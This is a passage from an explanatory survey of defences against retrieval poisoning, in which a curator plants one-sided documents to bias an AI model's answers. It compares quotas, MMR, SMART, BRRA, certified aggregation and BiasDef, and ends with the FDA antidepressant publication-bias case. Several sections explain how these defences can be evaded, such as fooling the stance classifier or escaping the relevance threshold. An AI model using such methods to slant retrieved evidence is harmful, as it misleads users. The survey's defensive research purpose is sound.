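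Yang and colleagues instead search once and set a quota. Their software retrieves 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as for, against or neutral. The model then receives the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If a group has too few documents, the software looks further down the list. The quota limits how many places one side can take, but the software doesn't try to identify which documents a curator planted.

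With seven one-sided documents added per topic, the quota moved the average stance of Claude Opus 4.8's answers from +0.37 to +0.15 when the added documents were supportive, and from −0.33 to +0.04 when they were opposed. The warning about unbalanced documents had much less effect on its own, but combining it with the quota brought both averages to +0.02. With no documents added, the quota and warning together barely changed the average stance, and a judge model's rating of the answers' coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5.

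The quota depends on the classifier, which mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents for 23% to 30% of questions. One question was whether electronic voting machines are the best voting method, and two planted documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. Their hostile tone led the classifier to label both as opposed to the machines, so they took the places reserved for the other side. The model received four planted documents out of five, one more than it would have had without the defence. The error was accidental, but a curator could cause it deliberately.

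### Penalising similarity

Older methods try to vary the results without labelling sides. The best known is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, designed to reduce repetition. It picks documents one at a time, and each choice is

$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\text{sim}(d,d_j)\Big]$$

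Here $R$ is the set of candidates, $S$ the set already chosen, and $q$ the question. Only relevance counts when $\lambda$ is 1, and only difference from the chosen documents counts when it is 0.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and MMR has already picked one of the curator's pages. These are invented scores for the next choice:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the chosen page | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
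| Same side, same argument | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Opposite side, same vocabulary | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Same side, new argument | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Loosely related page | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

MMR avoids the near-copy, but it ranks the opposing page last. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two pages with opposite views on one topic may use much the same words, so their vectors can be close together. Pages that a curator writes about different benefits of a product can avoid MMR's penalty for similarity, and so can a page that barely addresses the question.

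Yang and colleagues compared MMR with their quota and with a random choice from the top 20, leaving out the warning:

| Method | Planted documents among five (supporting / opposing) | Average stance (supporting / opposing) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant five | 1.74 / 1.42 | +0.37 / −0.33 |
| Random five of the top 20 | 1.27 / 1.15 | +0.33 / −0.23 |
| MMR | 1.05 / 0.90 | +0.20 / −0.15 |
| Quota | 1.18 / 0.99 | +0.15 / +0.04 |

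MMR let in the fewest planted documents, but when those documents were opposing ones, its answers were clearly more slanted than the quota's. With supporting documents, the difference could be due to chance. Counting planted documents therefore isn't enough to judge a defence, because the stance of the remaining documents matters too.

### Avoiding conflict and perturbing the question

Li, Hu and Wan (2024), in *SMART-RAG*, also penalise repetition, but they add a penalty for contradiction. A language model estimates how likely each pair of passages is to conflict. SMART then adjusts the similarity between the two:

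$$k_{ij}=\text{sim}(i,j)\,e^{-\gamma(1-c_{ij})}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the estimated probability of conflict and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. SMART avoids pairs with a high $k$, so it treats contradictory passages much as it treats duplicates.

For two passages, the diversity part of the score is $1-k^2$. If their similarity is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, this part is 0.87 for a pair that agrees and 0.36 for a pair that conflicts. Favoring agreement suits questions with one right answer, and SMART raised accuracy on a fact-checking benchmark from 91.1% to 93.5% compared with choosing by relevance alone. But it doesn't suit balancing a dispute, because if SMART picks a curator's article first, it is less likely to pick an article that contradicts it.

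Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, propose a defence that repeats the search with slightly different versions of the question, made by adding random noise to its vector. It favours passages that appear often and rank high across these searches. A passage built to match one exact vector should do badly on the others. Wang and colleagues call the attack they studied BRRA, but the rest of this section follows Wu and Saxena in using that name for the defence.

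An ordinary article that answers the question well does not have this weakness. It will also match most of the altered versions, and a method that rewards consistent ranking may rank it higher. Wu and Saxena add that random noise in a space with hundreds of dimensions changes the search results very little.

### What got through

Wu and Saxena tested all three methods against their one-sided articles. With these defences, more than 19% of the five retrieved passages still came from the curator when the curator added five or ten articles. With no defence, nearly all of the retrieved passages came from the curator when the curator added ten.

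The improvement came with a loss of relevant originals. Compared with undefended retrieval before the attack, MMR lost 47% to 65% of them, SMART 42% to 65%, and BRRA 22% to 98%, depending on how many articles the curator added. So a set of documents can contain few planted passages and still be poor, if pages that hardly address the question fill the free places.

### Combining separate answers

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, have the model answer from each group alone, and combine the answers. A planted passage can then affect only its own group's answer. If the number of planted passages stays below a set limit, they can prove a minimum quality for the combined answer to some questions, even when the attacker knows the method.

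Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the repeated answering. Their system forms every possible group of $n$ passages from the $K$ it retrieved, turns each group into a vector, and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors. The group at its centre supplies what the model reads. The guarantee needs most of the groups to be free of planted passages:

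$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the number of planted passages. Eight passages taken three at a time make 56 groups. One planted passage leaves 35 of them clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20. A curator with a quarter of the passages therefore already breaks the condition, while Wu and Saxena's curator often had almost all of them.

These methods target planted falsehoods, where honest passages mostly agree on the right answer, but honest passages disagree on disputed questions. If two honest passages say yes and two say no, a single planted passage decides a majority vote. Tan and colleagues' guarantee limits how far the combined vector can move, but a small movement might still move an answer from one side of a debate to the other.

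### Dropping the most relevant passages

To succeed, a planted passage must closely match the question and favour the curator's side. Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, therefore looks for a level of relevance at which the typical stance suddenly changes.

It starts with 20 candidates and records each one's relevance and polarization score, the measure of stance that Wu and Saxena also use for answers. It then tries every possible relevance threshold $t$ and compares the scores below it with the scores above it:

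$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\sum_y q_L(y;t)\,\ln\frac{q_L(y;t)}{q_R(y;t)}$$

Here $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the distributions of scores below and above $t$. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two distributions become less alike. BiasDef discards every passage that scores above the best threshold and passes on the five most relevant passages that remain. Suppose three passages have a relevance of about 0.9 and scores near +0.8, while the rest have a relevance below 0.8 and scores from −0.6 to +0.6. BiasDef would place the threshold between the two groups and discard the first three.

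The table shows the results on the disputed questions with the DeepSeek model. The last column follows from Wu and Saxena's comparisons of BiasDef with each alternative:

| Method | Relevant originals lost | Planted passages per relevant original, at worst | Answer bias cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | 47–65% | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| SMART | 42–65% | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| BRRA | 22–98% | 20 | 1.1 |
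| BiasDef | 6–25% | 0.4 | 6.3 |

Across other models and collections, BiasDef cut the bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 (Reddit conversations) to 8.6 (GPT-4.1 on the disputed questions). Its advantage over its best rival was that it kept more of the relevant original passages. It did not let in fewer planted ones, and with five or ten additions, 19% to 20% of the retrieved passages were still the curator's.

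BiasDef's results also varied more across questions than the averages suggest. It removed every planted passage for more than 70% of questions, so planted passages must have filled around half the places, or more, in the remaining questions to produce those averages. Wu and Saxena also measure answers with the same score that BiasDef uses to filter passages, so an independent judge of stance might find a smaller benefit.

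When there is no attack, BiasDef lowers the share of relevant originals from 0.64 to 0.56. It doesn't check whether anyone has planted passages. Some threshold always gives the largest difference, so BiasDef always discards the passages above it, which are the ones that match the question best.

### Are planted passages the most relevant?

Wu and Saxena prove that the ideal threshold separates planted passages from honest ones perfectly if every planted passage matches the question better than every honest one. In their tests, about 88% to 90% of planted passages on disputed questions matched better than every honest passage, as did 96% on HotpotQA and 80% on Reddit. They also prove that when planted and honest passages overlap in relevance, some errors are unavoidable, and the limit on those errors rises with the overlap.

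In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the overlap was much greater. The curator added seven documents per topic, but on average fewer than two reached the top five. Honest documents must have outranked most of the planted ones, so a threshold that removed the planted documents would have removed many honest ones too. Nobody seems to have tried BiasDef on that collection.

A curator could also try to escape the filter by choosing documents that are less relevant or take a milder stance. Wu and Saxena reply that a milder stance has less effect on the answer, and that escaping the filter would require precise knowledge of the existing passages, which their curator doesn't have. That assumption is reasonable for a private database, but on the open web anyone can run the search and read the pages that come up.

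Even when planted passages do rank highest, honest passages might share the pattern. Suppose a health agency publishes ten accurate pages about a vaccine, each written to answer a question that parents ask. The pages will match those questions closely and agree that the vaccine is safe. If the rest of the collection mixes news and forum posts, BiasDef will probably discard the agency's pages and keep the rest.

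### Balanced and representative

A quota has a related problem when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose 100 equally good studies have looked for a link between a vaccine and a disorder, and 97 found no link. Five studies drawn at random would include none of the three exceptions 86% of the time. A quota of two studies per side would always include two of the exceptions, so a reader who judges by counting studies would see an even split.

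The quota also makes the curator's job easier. Under ordinary ranking, two new pages that claim a link have to compete with all 100 studies, but under the quota they only have to outrank the three on their own side to take two of the five places. Yang and colleagues used only questions without an accepted answer, so their results can't show how often this would happen. Running separate searches for evidence for and against a claim carries the same risk if the system presents the two sets of results as equals.

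A *balanced* set gives each side equal space, while a *representative* one gives each side space in proportion to its share of the whole. If eight of the ten drug studies are positive, a balanced set of two studies from each side leaves a reader who takes them at face value at 43%, well below the hospital's 60%. A representative set of four positive studies and one negative would take the reader to 82%, and the full record supports 96%. The representative set falls short of the full record because five studies contain less information than ten, not because it is biased.

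Agrawal and colleagues, at Amazon, try to make search results representative of the opinions in a collection. A language model labels the opinions in each document before indexing, so that searches can use the labels. The researchers measure success by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one distribution of opinions into another. If opinions are only positive or negative, and these are one unit apart, the distance is the difference in the share that is positive, so a collection that is 80% positive and results that are 60% positive are 0.2 apart.

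On sellers' forums and hotel reviews, the labels reduced this distance by 18% to 48%. But a set with more representative opinions can be less representative of the people who hold them. On the forums, the labels reduced the share of business-size categories covered by the retrieved documents from 78% to 68%.

More importantly, Agrawal and colleagues treat the collection as a sample of the population's opinions. This is reasonable for hotel reviews if guests wrote them independently, but a curator can change the collection. If a collection has five pages on each side and a curator adds ten for one side, that side has 75% of the pages, and a perfectly representative retriever would give it about four places out of five. A quota for each side would prevent this shift, but it would also over-represent the two pages about the vaccine.

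To choose documents in the right proportions, a retrieval system has to count independent studies or sources, including those that never reached the collection. If it matches the share of pages instead, it will give extra space to a study that someone has written up ten times.

### Five documents with two possible histories

Inspecting the retrieved documents cannot prove that someone selected them, because an honest collection could produce the same set. A manufacturer that ran five studies and got five positive results has the same file as one that ran ten, got five positive results and hid the other five. A program that reads only the file cannot tell the two manufacturers apart.

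The file can still be grounds for suspicion. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{curated}\mid s)}{P(\text{honest}\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{curated})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{curated})}{P(s\mid\text{honest})}$$

where $s$ is the set of documents. Suppose half of all drugs work. An honest manufacturer that runs five studies will get five positives about 9% of the time. A curator who runs ten will have five positives to show about 66% of the time. The all-positive file is therefore 7.4 times as likely to come from a curator. If one manufacturer in ten is a curator, the reader should put the chance of selection at 45%. An alarm that went off for every such file would be wrong more often than right.

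A more careful curator could show four positive studies and one negative. That file is only 3.6 times as likely with a curator as without one, and the probability that someone selected the studies falls to 29%. To reach either figure, the reader also had to know how common curators are and how many studies they run, neither of which is in the documents.

A reader who deals with the same source repeatedly has more evidence to judge it by. If one company supplies files on twenty different drugs, each containing five studies, and every study is positive, luck is no longer a believable explanation. But a system that answers one user's question usually has only one file. The Grounded Monitor was in this position too and had trouble telling a misleading feed from a well-argued true one.

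### Looking outside the file

Courts can order a party to produce documents it left out, or punish the party for not volunteering them. A retrieval system can't do either, but it can sometimes search other sources.

An independent search is the easiest check to add, but it has to cover a different collection, since a new query to the manufacturer's knowledge base will only find the manufacturer's files. Schlichtkrull argues that agents should look for outside evidence about a claim and about whoever made it, and consult fact-checks where they can. To save time, they would check only the claims that matter most.

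Schlichtkrull's experiment suggests that criticism of a document's source helps models more than a refutation of the document. Without any help, the models passed on nearly nine in ten of the misleading documents. That fell to 39% on average when they also saw a refutation, and to 15% when they saw a critical note about the source instead. This is encouraging because only the note could honestly accompany an accurate document. However, the test included false documents, and a model that rejects everything from a source with a stake in the issue would also reject sound studies.

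Even a simple count of the studies helps a sceptical reader, and it can also supply information that a balanced set leaves out. If the system shows two studies from each side and adds that eight of the ten studies were positive, a reader who uses the count can reach 96%.

Random samples help when nobody has time to read everything, but they have to come from the complete list. Yang and colleagues' random choice helped little because it drew from the 20 most relevant documents, where the planted ones were already concentrated. Suppose instead that an auditor has a list of all ten drug studies and picks some at random to look up in the manufacturer's file. If five are missing from the file, the auditor has a 50% chance of finding a missing study with one draw, 78% with two and 92% with three. Rare omissions are harder to catch. If the list is long and only one study in twenty is missing from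 the file, the auditor needs about fourteen draws for an even chance of finding a missing one.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Counts and random samples both depend on a list that the curator doesn't control. Medicine has such lists. For example, drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trial they intend to use in support of an application to sell a drug, and the agency reviews the results itself. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article about each trial.

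| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the files, so selective publication inflated it by about a third. The drugs did work, in that each one beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials in the FDA's files.

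If an assistant draws five of the 51 articles at random, all five will look positive 73% of the time. If it could draw from all 74 trials and use the FDA's judgments, all five would be positive only 3% of the time. This difference arises even though the retriever is neutral, because the selection took place before any document reached the collection.

None of the retrieval methods could have found the 23 unpublished trials. Searching for evidence both for and against the drugs might have turned up the three articles that reported unfavourable results, and a quota would have included two of them. The resulting split of two for and two against happens to be close to the true record of 38 to 36, but the quota would have produced the same split if the published record had been accurate.

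Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. An answer can therefore be one-sided even when no single person chose which documents were available. Some of the selection also happened within documents. Eleven articles presented results that were not positive as if they were. These articles were easy to find, so checking only whether each trial had an article would have missed the problem. Finding it required comparing each article with the regulator's account of the same trial.

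A retrieval system could do some of this automatically. Given a question about a drug, it could look up the drug's registered trials, match their registration numbers to the documents it has retrieved, and tell the model that those documents cover, for example, only five of ten trials. It could also use the numbers to detect when ten articles describe the same trial. But a register of trials doesn't always contain their results. Dai and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than half of the trials due to report results did so within the required year. For a trial without results, the system could tell the model that the trial exists but not what it found, and the model would have to decide how much to infer from the missing results.

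Most subjects have no register. Nobody keeps a complete list of the arguments about carbon rules, the internal emails of a building contractor, or the facts that a local news site chose not to report about a candidate. An independent search can still find what other people have published on these subjects, but it can't find a document that only the curator has, or even show that one exists.
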